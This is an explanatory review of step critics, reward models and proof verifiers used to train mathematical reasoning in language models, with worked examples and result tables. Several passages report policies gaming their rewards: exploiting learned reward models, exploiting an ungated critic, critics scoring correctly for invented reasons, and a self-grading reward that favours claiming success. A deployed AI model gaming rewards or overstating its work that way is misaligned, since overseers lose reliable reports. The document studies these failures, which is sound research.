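1. The policy writes several candidates for the next step, each as Python code with the reasoning in a comment.
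2. A program runs each candidate together with the code from the earlier steps and discards any that fail to run.
3. The search extends the remaining candidates to final answers, which an answer checker marks.
4. The policy trains on the two correct solutions to each problem whose steps scored highest on average.
5. The critic trains on pairs of better and worse steps.

Running the code prevents arithmetic errors because Python does the calculation, but it doesn't show whether the calculation was the right one to do. Adding ten dollars to Lena's bill and applying the false rule both run without an error.

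A step's score is the average over all finished solutions that pass through it, counting 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. If 12 of 16 solutions are right, the score is (12 − 4)/16 = 0.5. This is the soft rollout label, 12/16 = 0.75, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

Guan and colleagues thought these scores too imprecise to train a critic on directly. The scores could separate good steps from bad ones but not reliably rank two good steps. For each point in a solution, they therefore chose the two highest-scoring steps that led to right answers and the two lowest-scoring steps that led to wrong ones. They trained the critic to score each good step above each bad one, using the Bradley-Terry formula, which is also used to train preference models on answers that people have compared. They call this critic a process preference model. It no longer has to learn whether a step should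 score 0.5 or 0.6, but a step that uses the false rule could still be chosen as a good one.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 236-billion-parameter model, wrote the solutions for the first round because a 7-billion-parameter model could not yet produce good enough data. The smaller model took over in the second round, with 16 searches per problem instead of 8, and this produced the first reliable critic. That critic guided the search in the third round. In the fourth, the team searched up to 128 more times on problems still unsolved. The share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 60% in the first round to 90% in the fourth, and from 21% to 81% for olympiad problems.

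The team checked 20 of the remaining unsolved problems by hand and found that 19 had wrong answers in the key. Some of these wrong answers probably came from GPT-4, which had written extra problems. The team kept a GPT-4 problem if at least 3 of GPT-4's 10 solutions agreed on the answer.

The table shows accuracy after each round. The "Old policy, new critic" column always uses the policy from the first round, so only the critic changes between rows.

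| | MATH, policy alone | MATH, old policy, new critic | MATH, both updated | AIME 2024, policy alone | AIME 2024, both updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.8% | | | 0.0% | |
| Round 1 | 69.6% | 75.2% | 75.2% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Round 2 | 73.6% | 84.1% | 86.6% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| Round 3 | 75.8% | 85.2% | 87.0% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| Round 4 | 78.4% | 87.0% | 89.4% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

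With a larger search, the final system scored 90.0% on MATH and 53.3% on AIME, compared with 85.5% and 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading model of the time. AIME is an American competition for strong secondary-school students. Its 2024 set has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Better critics account for most of the improvement in search. With the first-round policy, replacing the first critic with the last raised accuracy on MATH by 11.8 points. Replacing the policy as well added 2.4. The second critic accounted for 8.9 of the 11.8 points, and the next two updates added 1.1 and 1.8. The first critic was poor because it was trained on too few searches, and its data came from a different model. The results strongly support training a critic on plenty of data from the policy it will score, but give weaker support for updating it again every round.

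The critic also improved the policy's training data. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on different sets of solutions. The model scored 72.4% on MATH when trained on correct solutions sampled at random from the third-round policy, 73.4% when trained on those that an outcome critic ranked highest, and 78.4% when trained on solutions from the critic-guided search. Some of this gain may come from the harder problems that only the search could solve, but the result is still good evidence that a step critic can contribute more to self-training than an answer checker alone.

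Training the critic on pairs rather than directly on the step scores mattered less. With search, the pair-trained critic reached 89.4% on MATH, against 88.2% for the one trained on scores. An outcome critic reached 82.6%, but it chose among finished solutions without tree search, so the gap doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

Guan and colleagues describe their method as working "without distillation from superior models", which seems inconsistent with the first round. The policy trained on solutions from a model more than 30 times its size, and did not surpass that model's 75.3% on MATH until the third round. Without search, the final policy scored 78.4%, below the 82.6% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had trained from the same starting model, though rStar-Math did much better on AIME. As with AlphaLLM, some of the system's ability still depended on search.

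### DeepSeek-R1 rewards the final answer

In the same month, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that a policy could learn to reason without a step critic, tree search or worked solutions to imitate. The first of its two models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from the DeepSeek-V3 base model. For mathematics problems, the reward gave equal weight to whether the final answer matched the known one and whether the model kept its reasoning in a marked section separate from the answer. For programming problems, the model's code had to pass a set of tests.

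The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had introduced in 2024 as a simpler alternative to PPO. A reinforcement-learning method has to decide whether a reward is better or worse than expected. PPO usually learns a value function for this, which Yang and colleagues note can be as large as the policy itself. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the expectation. The advantage of answer *i*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

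*A*_i = (*r*_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy answers Lena's question four times and an answer checker gives the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5, and each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the right answers (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Training then makes every token of the first and fourth answers more likely and every token of the second and third less likely. Like PPO, GRPO limits how far a single update can move these probabilities, and it adds a small penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the policy.

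| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

GRPO reinforces a correct answer more strongly when few of the sampled answers are correct. When every answer fails, the rewards are all the same, so the model has nothing to learn from. Because all the tokens in an answer share one advantage, GRPO reinforces the false discount rule as much as a sound step if both lead to $85.

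DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per update, for 10,400 updates. That produced about 5.3 million solutions, compared with at most 14,300 training examples for AlphaLLM. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single answer, and to 86.7% with a majority vote. The policy's answers also grew much longer as it began to check its work, find errors and try other approaches, which is some of what a tree search does. These scores are far above rStar-Math's, but DeepSeek-V3 is also a far larger model, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better.

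DeepSeek says it avoided learned reward models in reasoning tasks because the policy tended to exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them to prevent this would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. The second reason is a direct objection to systems like rStar-Math.

The team also describes unsuccessful attempts to use step critics and tree search. It found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether a step was correct. Models didn't label steps well enough, and having people do it would not scale. Tree search faced many more possible continuations than in chess, and limiting how many it explored could leave it stuck with mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a value model that was itself difficult to train. The team doesn't present these setbacks as proof that the methods can't work, and elsewhere suggests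 that tree search could still help the finished model at test time.

The second model, DeepSeek-R1, still used learned critics for requests that no program could check. DeepSeek trained a preference model on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier model had judged, and a safety critic on 106,000 labelled responses. To limit bias, the judge compared each pair four times in random order, and the chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. Even so, the team used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final stage, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. R1-Zero, which had no such critic, won 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 87.6% for R1. R1 also had other training, but rewarding checked answers in mathematics and programming was not enough to make a model good at open-ended requests.

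### Why the step critics had disappointed

Poor labels were one reason that step critics had underperformed. In January 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team published an audit of how it had trained its own critics, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The team compared critics trained on rollout labels, on labels written by a language model acting as judge, and on human labels. The critics trained on rollout labels were the worst at finding errors. The team attributes this to noise and to the labels' dependence on the model that writes the rollouts.

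The audit measured this with ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts had located the first error, if there was one. The critic has to find the same step or report that the solution has no error. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and on sound ones, so the score is low if either accuracy is low. A critic that accepts every step scores zero because it misses the error in every faulty solution.

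The team responded with a consensus filter. They took 860,000 solutions that had rollout labels, asked the judge to locate the first error in each, and kept a solution only if the judge's location matched the rollout label. About 40% of the solutions, or roughly 344,000, passed. A critic trained on these did significantly better on ProcessBench than one trained on the full set with rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels.

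For Lena's bill, the judge might mark the false discount rule as an error while the rollouts indicated no error. The filter would then discard the solution, so the critic would no longer learn that the rule is sound, but it wouldn't learn that the rule is wrong either. If the rollouts and the judge both produce the same wrong label, the filter keeps the solution with that label.

The three critics performed almost equally well when the Qwen team used them to choose the best of several solutions, so reranking again hid differences in how well they judge steps. Later results show that the critic that judges steps better can even be the worse one for reranking. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained one critic on human step labels and another only on whether solutions ended correctly. The critic trained on step labels scored higher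 on ProcessBench, 58.3 to 56.2, but its reranking accuracy was lower, at 72.0% against 74.2%.

Better labels don't make a critic reliable on harder problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) examined scores from the critic that Qwen released after the audit. The critic distinguished right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well on MATH500, but it gave low scores to many correct solutions on olympiad problems and on DAPO-MATH, a harder training set.

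### When every answer is wrong

The case for step feedback is strongest where GRPO learns nothing. If a policy solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* answers all receive the same reward is

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

With a success rate of 1 in 10, the chance that all 16 answers in a group receive the same reward is about 19%. At 1 in 100 it is about 85%, and nearly all of those groups contain only failures. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 41.7% of MATH training problems and 79.2% of DAPO-MATH problems. One pass of GRPO through the data reduced these shares only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

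Step feedback could help the policy learn from such failures if it is more reliable than earlier critics' scores. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. Researchers later used a similar comparison for software tests. A separate model, called the prover, generates the rollouts used to measure this change. The prover must not be too strong or too weak, because if it always reached the right answer, or never did, every step would get a reward of zero.

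PRIME, which Cui and colleagues published in February 2025, makes it cheaper to retrain the critic. Its critic is a language model that learns only from checked final answers, but its design gives a reward for every token:

reward = β · ln(critic's probability of the token / reference model's probability of the token)

If the critic gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token's reward is 0.69β. Training adjusts the critic so that the sum of these rewards predicts whether the whole solution is right. The answers in each new batch of the policy's solutions are already checked for GRPO or a similar method, so the same results can update the critic without step labels. The critic still has to learn which tokens matter from results that show only whether a whole solution is right.

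VeriGate, from May 2026, uses a step critic to supply rewards only when every answer in a group is wrong. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, it uses ordinary GRPO without the critic. It also ignores the critic if all the answers are right.

For each step in a failed group, VeriGate sums the critic's scores for that step and every later step in the same solution, so a step gets credit for what follows it. It then subtracts the group's average from each sum and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with whole answers. Suppose one failed solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The sums are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first, and 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. Their average is about 0.73, so training encourages the first two steps of the first solution and only the first step of the second.

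Summing the scores puts later steps at a disadvantage because they have fewer scores to add. If a solution has three equally good steps at 0.9 each, its sums are 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9, so the last step looks worst. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the policy gains nothing from behavior that raises all the sums in a group by the same amount or multiplies them by the same factor. The proof doesn't cover adding steps that the critic scores highly, which raises the sums of earlier steps.

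The table shows the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on six mathematics tests, calculated from the published scores. "Gated" means the critic is used only when every answer fails.

| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checked answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Step critic only, scores multiplied together | 10.0% |
| Step critic only, later scores added | 21.7% |
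| Gated critic, scores multiplied together | 26.7% |
| Gated critic, each step's own score | 25.3% |
| Gated critic, later scores added (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

The gate made much more difference than the way of combining scores. Without it, the policy learned to exploit the critic when training on the multiplied scores. VeriGate's gain over GRPO was 3.0 points. The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, "about 20%", because it averages the percentage increase on each test. One competition set, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%, accounts for about two thirds of the gain. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the average rose by 1.6 points, from 42.0% to 43.6%. On problems still unsolved after one pass of GRPO, step scores gave training a direction, but the policy's final answers were right less than 2% of the time even with VeriGate.

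### What step critics added in autumn 2026

The gains reported for newer critics are similar. The rows in this table use different policies, problems and tests, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Method | GRPO alone | With the critic | What the critic needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGate, 1.5-billion policy | 24.8% | 27.8% | A step critic of 7 billion parameters |
| VeriGate, 7-billion policy | 42.0% | 43.6% | The same critic |
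| Gan and colleagues | 63.0% | 65.4% | A 4-billion critic, human step labels and checked answers |

Gan and colleagues, writing in September, designed their critic for models that correct themselves. OpenAI's human labels stop at the first error, but a current model may notice the $110 and go back. Their critic therefore estimates two probabilities for each step: that it breaks a sound argument, and that it repairs a broken one. If *p* is the chance that the argument is sound, then

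new *p* = old *p* × (1 − chance of breaking) + (1 − old *p*) × chance of repair

Suppose the $110 step has a 0.9 chance of breaking the argument, which lowers *p* from 1 to 0.1. The next step returns to $100 and subtracts the discount correctly. It has a 0.8 chance of repairing the argument and no chance of breaking it, so *p* rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Because the final *p* depends on every earlier step, the critic can learn from checked answers as well as human step labels. The critic was trained on a fifth of OpenAI's PRM800K labels and three times as many examples with only a final result, using eight high-end graphics processors.

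With a gate like VeriGate's, this critic raised the average over six tests by 2.4 points. The gain came entirely from AIME, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%, while the average over the other five tests fell from 70.9% to 70.7%. Because AIME is a small competition set, the result needs to be replicated before it is strong evidence that the method works.

The six other critics in the same experiment, all used behind the gate, did worse, scoring between 59.0% and 63.3%. Only two beat GRPO, by 0.1 and 0.3 points. The critic trained only on human step labels scored lowest, slightly below the 59.2% of the policy before any reinforcement learning. Restricting a poor critic to failed groups therefore doesn't make it safe to use, especially on hard problems where most groups fail.

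In November, Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) tried a much smaller critic, with about 46 million parameters, in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*. As the policy writes a solution, the critic takes as input the policy's internal numbers representing each token and the attention weights that determine which earlier tokens influence it. The researchers train the critic to rank right solutions above wrong ones and periodically retrain it on new solutions from the policy. They call it a process reward model, but it gives one score to a whole solution. The policy's training adds that score, minus the group's average score, to the usual GRPO advantage.

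Average accuracy on four tests rose from 33.4% to 34.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, but only from 45.5% to 45.7% for a 4-billion-parameter one. The chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts rose by about 3.4 points for both. The larger policy could therefore solve more of the problems occasionally, but was hardly more reliable on a single attempt. The critic takes little compute to run, but it needs access to the policy's internal activity, which a developer can't get from a model available only as an online service.

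In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) give step feedback without a critic during training. They object that labeling data for step critics is expensive, and that the critics slow training and judge whether steps look plausible instead of whether they lead to the answer. They instead collect correct solutions from several strong models and have GPT-5.2 pick out the intermediate results these solutions share. A program then searches the policy's solution for these results, which serve as checkpoints. Lena's problem might have two checkpoints, the $100 total and the $90 bill. A solution that reaches $100 and then $110 has passed one of them, so it can earn partial credit where GRPO would give it none.

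The researchers report that these rewards consistently improved on GRPO and a related method, but the signal is modest. They measured how well the share of checkpoints a solution passed separated right solutions from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. This share scored 76.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions but only 63.0 for those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had played no part in choosing the checkpoints. The program also can't recognise a valid solution that takes an unusual route, or reject the false discount rule, which passes both of Lena's checkpoints.

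Preparing the checkpoints requires models that can already solve the problem. Yan and colleagues excluded any problem for which they could not collect at least three correct solutions. This approach suits a small policy learning from stronger models, but a frontier model would have no checkpoints for problems that no model can yet solve.

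## 2025 to 2026: proof critics that give reasons and are themselves checked

In January 2025 DeepSeek dropped learned critics for mathematics and rewarded its policy only for checked answers. Ten months later, its researchers went back to a learned critic. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. A policy can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, as in Lena's $85, and many problems have no final answer to compare. For example, every attempt to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers ends with the same sentence, and the attempts differ only in the argument before it.

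Shao and colleagues note that models trained on checked answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. The team therefore trained one critic to assess proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose and a second to check the first one's objections.

### Reasons before the verdict

Most earlier critics returned a number with no explanation. In 2024 several groups had their critics write text instead. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) describes one version in which the critic answers "Yes" or "No" and the probability of "Yes" is the score. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) had the critic write out its reasoning before the verdict.

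On Lena's bill, such a critic might write that step 2 takes ten dollars off any bill, that ten percent of $60 is only $6, and that the rule is therefore false. It would then answer "No". A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so the verdict can use the $60 calculation. Developers can also sample several analyses of the same solution and combine the verdicts. A model wrote the explanations used to train these critics, and they sometimes contained mistakes, but the critics still learned to find subtle errors from them.

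### Training a critic on experts' scores

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems that ask for proofs, mostly from mathematical olympiads and similar contests. A DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first attempts were short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample:

- **1** for a complete and rigorous proof
- **0.5** for sound overall logic with minor errors or missing details
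- **0** for a fatal error or a serious gap

The critic had to list the problems it found in a proof and then give one of these scores. GRPO, the method DeepSeek had used with checked answers, trained it with the reward

score reward = 1 − |critic's score − experts' score|

An analysis that left out the list or the score earned nothing.

A critic could earn this reward by giving the right score for an invented reason. Suppose the experts gave Lena's solution 0 because of the false discount rule. A critic that also gave 0, but objected that 80 + 20 is not 100, would earn the full reward. A policy that tried to follow this objection would change the wrong step.

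To close the loophole, experts graded a set of the critic's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, for whether the stated problems existed and justified the score. The team trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades and multiplied its grade into the critic's reward:

critic's reward = format × score reward × meta-verifier's grade

The critic that objects to 80 + 20 now earns 0, because the meta-verifier should grade its analysis 0. The average grade of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave those grades, and the critic was trained to earn high grades from it. Some of the rise may therefore come from analyses that the meta-verifier overrates. New grades from experts would be better evidence.

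### A reward for admitting failure

The team could now use the critic's scores to train a policy to write proofs. They also wanted the policy to find its own mistakes, but when it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the critic easily found flaws.

Shao and colleagues therefore had the policy finish each response with an analysis and a score of its own. If *s* is the critic's score for the proof, *s*′ is the policy's own score and *m* is the grade for the policy's analysis, then

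reward = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

The table shows the reward when *m* is 1.

| Critic's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A failed proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the policy grades it as failed and 0 if the policy grades it as perfect. A sound proof that the policy grades correctly receives 1. Fixing a detected error is therefore the policy's best option, since it can raise the reward from 0.24 to 1.

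But the formula encourages the policy to guess when it is unsure. Suppose a proof has probability *p* of scoring 1 and will otherwise score 0. Calling it perfect adds 0.24*p* on average, and calling it a failure adds 0.24(1 − *p*), so claiming success earns more whenever *p* is above one half. Rating the proof 0.5 adds 0.12 either way, which is never better than the best guess. The reward also measures honesty only by agreement with the critic. If the critic misses a flaw, the policy earns the full reward for a wrong proof that it calls perfect.

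### Labels without experts

As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the critic needed new labelled proofs to keep up. Experts took longer and longer to grade them. The team first gave the experts several of the critic's analyses to work from, then automated the whole process:

1. The critic writes several separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the model writes several meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
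3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a problem that survives this check, the proof gets 1.
5. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

This procedure replaced the experts entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. They base it on the observations that checking a stated objection is easier than finding one, and that more analyses give more chances to catch a flaw. If a single analysis catches a flaw 10% of the time, 32 independent analyses will all miss it only about 3% of the time. However, if the critic can't recognise a flaw at all, no number of analyses will catch it. The proof then gets a label of 1, and the next critic learns to accept similar proofs.

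### Who graded the contests

Shao and colleagues tested their policy on 91 problems of their own and found that it wrote better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They graded the proofs with the same critic whose scores they had used to train the policy, so the comparison favours their policy.

Mathematical experts graded the proofs for three contests, which is much stronger evidence. The system began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In every round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses and wrote a revised proof for each pair, for 512 new proofs in total. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds. The experts graded the highest-scoring proof.

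| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 analyses, and on the others the policy could usually identify the real gaps in its own work. The critic could therefore pick out sound proofs when given this much computation. The contests don't show how reliable a single analysis is, and the policy's reward during training depends on far fewer than 64 analyses.

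### Learning to find one's own mistakes

DeepSeek needed experts to grade proofs and then to grade analyses. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) replaced both sets of grades with reference solutions. A model that can't find the flaw in its own attempt can often find it when shown a correct solution, because it only has to compare the two.

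The method uses the same model as teacher and student. Both receive the problem and the attempt, but only the teacher receives the reference solution. The student writes a verdict with comments, and training moves the probabilities it assigns to that text towards the teacher's. Training also rewards correct verdicts. Afterwards, the student works as a critic without reference solutions.

Wu and Raghunathan tested it in May 2026 with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as both policy and critic. The policy revised its solutions for up to 20 rounds in response to the critic's comments. On competition problems that it had originally solved sometimes, but less than 20% of the time, accuracy reached 20.6% with an untrained critic and 27.4% with the trained one. On problems that it had failed in all 32 attempts, the trained critic raised accuracy to 5.5%. Qwen3-32B, which is four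 times as large, scored 17.8% and 2.7% on the two sets without a critic. Training the critic helped much more on science questions that the smaller model had always failed, raising accuracy from 2.1% to 21.0%.

The researchers also tried a meta-verifier, which had little effect. But they used GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, and their problems had final answers, so this is weak evidence against meta-verification for proofs.

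A second experiment took a policy that had stopped improving when trained on checked answers alone, and trained it with the critic's comments on its attempts. The reward still came from an answer checker, so a false accept by the critic could not earn a reward for a wrong answer. This table averages results over the two sets of competition problems.

| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of revision |
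|---|---|---|
| Checked answers only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| With the policy's own comments | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With the trained critic's comments | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The policy's own comments improved first attempts nearly as much as the trained critic's did, so most of that gain came from practising revision. The trained critic made more of a difference over many rounds.

Practice in judging can also make a model better at solving. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one version of each of three Qwen models to solve problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. The table gives average accuracy in solving problems from six mathematics tests, and accuracy in judging another model's solutions.

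| Parameters | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as the others, and the largest did so with about a quarter of the text. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve doesn't teach a model to judge. Their figures support this for the two smaller models, but training the largest to solve improved its judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training it to judge.

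### Too lenient or too strict

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested critics on harder proofs, from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. Experts graded 888 model-written proofs, reading each to the end because the first error is often harmless and the fatal one comes later. In the table, a rejection counts as "for the right reason" if the critic's explanation also matched the experts'. The critics in the table were leading models in July 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

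| Critic | Sound proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | Wrong proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The last two columns differ because a critic can judge a proof correctly but give the wrong reason, as DeepSeek had found in training. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 sound proofs, and in 94 cases it had treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error.

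On problems used to test both proof writing and criticism, models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.78. Proof-writing skill had a correlation of only 0.21 with overall skill as a critic, because some strong provers were too strict. Developers therefore can't assume that their best policy will also be their best critic.

Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a critic to grade the proofs in their benchmark. They tested each version on 94 proofs kept out of training.

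| Version of the critic | Sound proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Rewarded for its reasons as well | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert-graded proofs added | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs added as sound examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepts only if all eight passes accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

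Most of the extra expert-graded proofs were wrong, which made the critic too strict. To balance this, the team had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, and kept the repairs that other strong models accepted. The critic then did better than GPT-5.5, which accepted 63.2% of the correct proofs in this set and rejected 80.0% of the wrong ones. The set has only 94 proofs, so small differences between rows mean little.

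In the last row, the critic assesses each proof eight times, and one rejection fails it. If every pass had an independent 81.4% chance of accepting a sound proof, all eight would accept it only about 19% of the time. All eight actually accepted 79.4% of the time, so the passes mostly gave the same verdict on the same proof. This agreement makes sound proofs less likely to be rejected, but it also means the passes tend to miss the same errors. Eight passes of one critic are therefore much weaker evidence than eight mathematicians working separately, and the same caution applies to DeepSeek's 64.

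*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible cause of both kinds of mistake. The researchers suspected that the critic was already inclined to accept or reject a step before it wrote the paragraph about it, and that the paragraph then justified the verdict. In one of their examples, a solution simplifies (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44 instead of *x* + 59, and the critic, Qwen3-8B, repeated the faulty calculation and accepted it.

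To test this, they had critics assess each faulty solution 16 times and kept the solutions where a critic sometimes caught the error and sometimes accepted it. They compared the critic's activations at the paragraph break just before it discussed the faulty step, and used the average difference between the two outcomes as a direction for strictness. When they added this direction to Qwen3-8B's activations, the model recalculated the expression and found the mistake.

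Pushing the critic the same way on every solution caught more errors but also rejected more sound solutions. VerifySteer first estimates from the critic's internal numbers whether a solution is right, then pushes the critic to be more lenient if it seems right and stricter if it seems wrong. On the step-checking test ProcessBench, a 1.7-billion-parameter critic scored 3.7 points higher with VerifySteer than with a vote among several analyses, and used a quarter of the computation. If the first estimate is wrong, though, VerifySteer pushes the critic towards the wrong verdict.

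### When a correct review changes nothing

A good objection helps only if the policy acts on it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) compared two ways for copies of one model to work together on 4,181 competition problems. In one, a pipeline, one copy plans, another writes the solution and a third reviews it. In the other, a group discussion, three copies work on a shared answer and can submit it only when all three approve. Both systems can try again after a wrong submission.

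| | Pipeline with a reviewer | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Average tokens per problem | 400,351 | 616,499 |

The pipeline had the more accurate reviewer but solved fewer problems, because two thirds of its useful criticism had no effect on the next answer. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each criticism lowered accuracy. Putting the criticism directly into the text the solver was working from closed only part of the gap.

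The two systems differ in several ways, and Yang and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause. The rule that all three copies must approve probably explains much of the difference, since a single objection can block an answer. Unlike Wu and Raghunathan's solvers, these also had not been trained to use criticism. Still, the result is a good reason to measure how often a policy acts on its critic's comments, as well as how often the comments are right.

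### Checking a proof in parts

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, looked at why computers can check proofs in formal languages such as Lean so easily. Every step has one exact meaning, and the proof consists of parts that a program can check separately. Their method keeps ordinary prose but borrows the separate parts:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its assumptions, its conclusion and an argument.
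2. It checks each module on its own, taking the results that the module relies on as proved.
3. It decides which of the resulting objections are serious enough to count.
4. It repeats the process several times and rejects the proof if any run does.

One proof from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how this helps. An early lemma states that a set can't contain both a number *d* and its negative, −*d*. A later module uses the lemma as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. But a set can contain 1 and −2 without violating the lemma. The mismatch is easier to see when the lemma is next to the argument that uses it than when they are several pages apart.

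With GPT-5.4 mini as the critic, the method and an ordinary judge both found about 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*, the olympiad-level test from 2025, but the method raised fewer false objections. On 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, it found considerably more of the errors than the judge did. Its main weakness is that rewriting a proof can change what the proof claims. An added step compares the new version with the original and corrects any differences.

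### What Lean certifies

Lean checks proofs by applying fixed rules, so a policy can't influence the result with a confident tone or a familiar phrase. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Writing such proofs used to be extremely slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In May 2026 Barkallah and colleagues still said that formalising new research took months or years. In September Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

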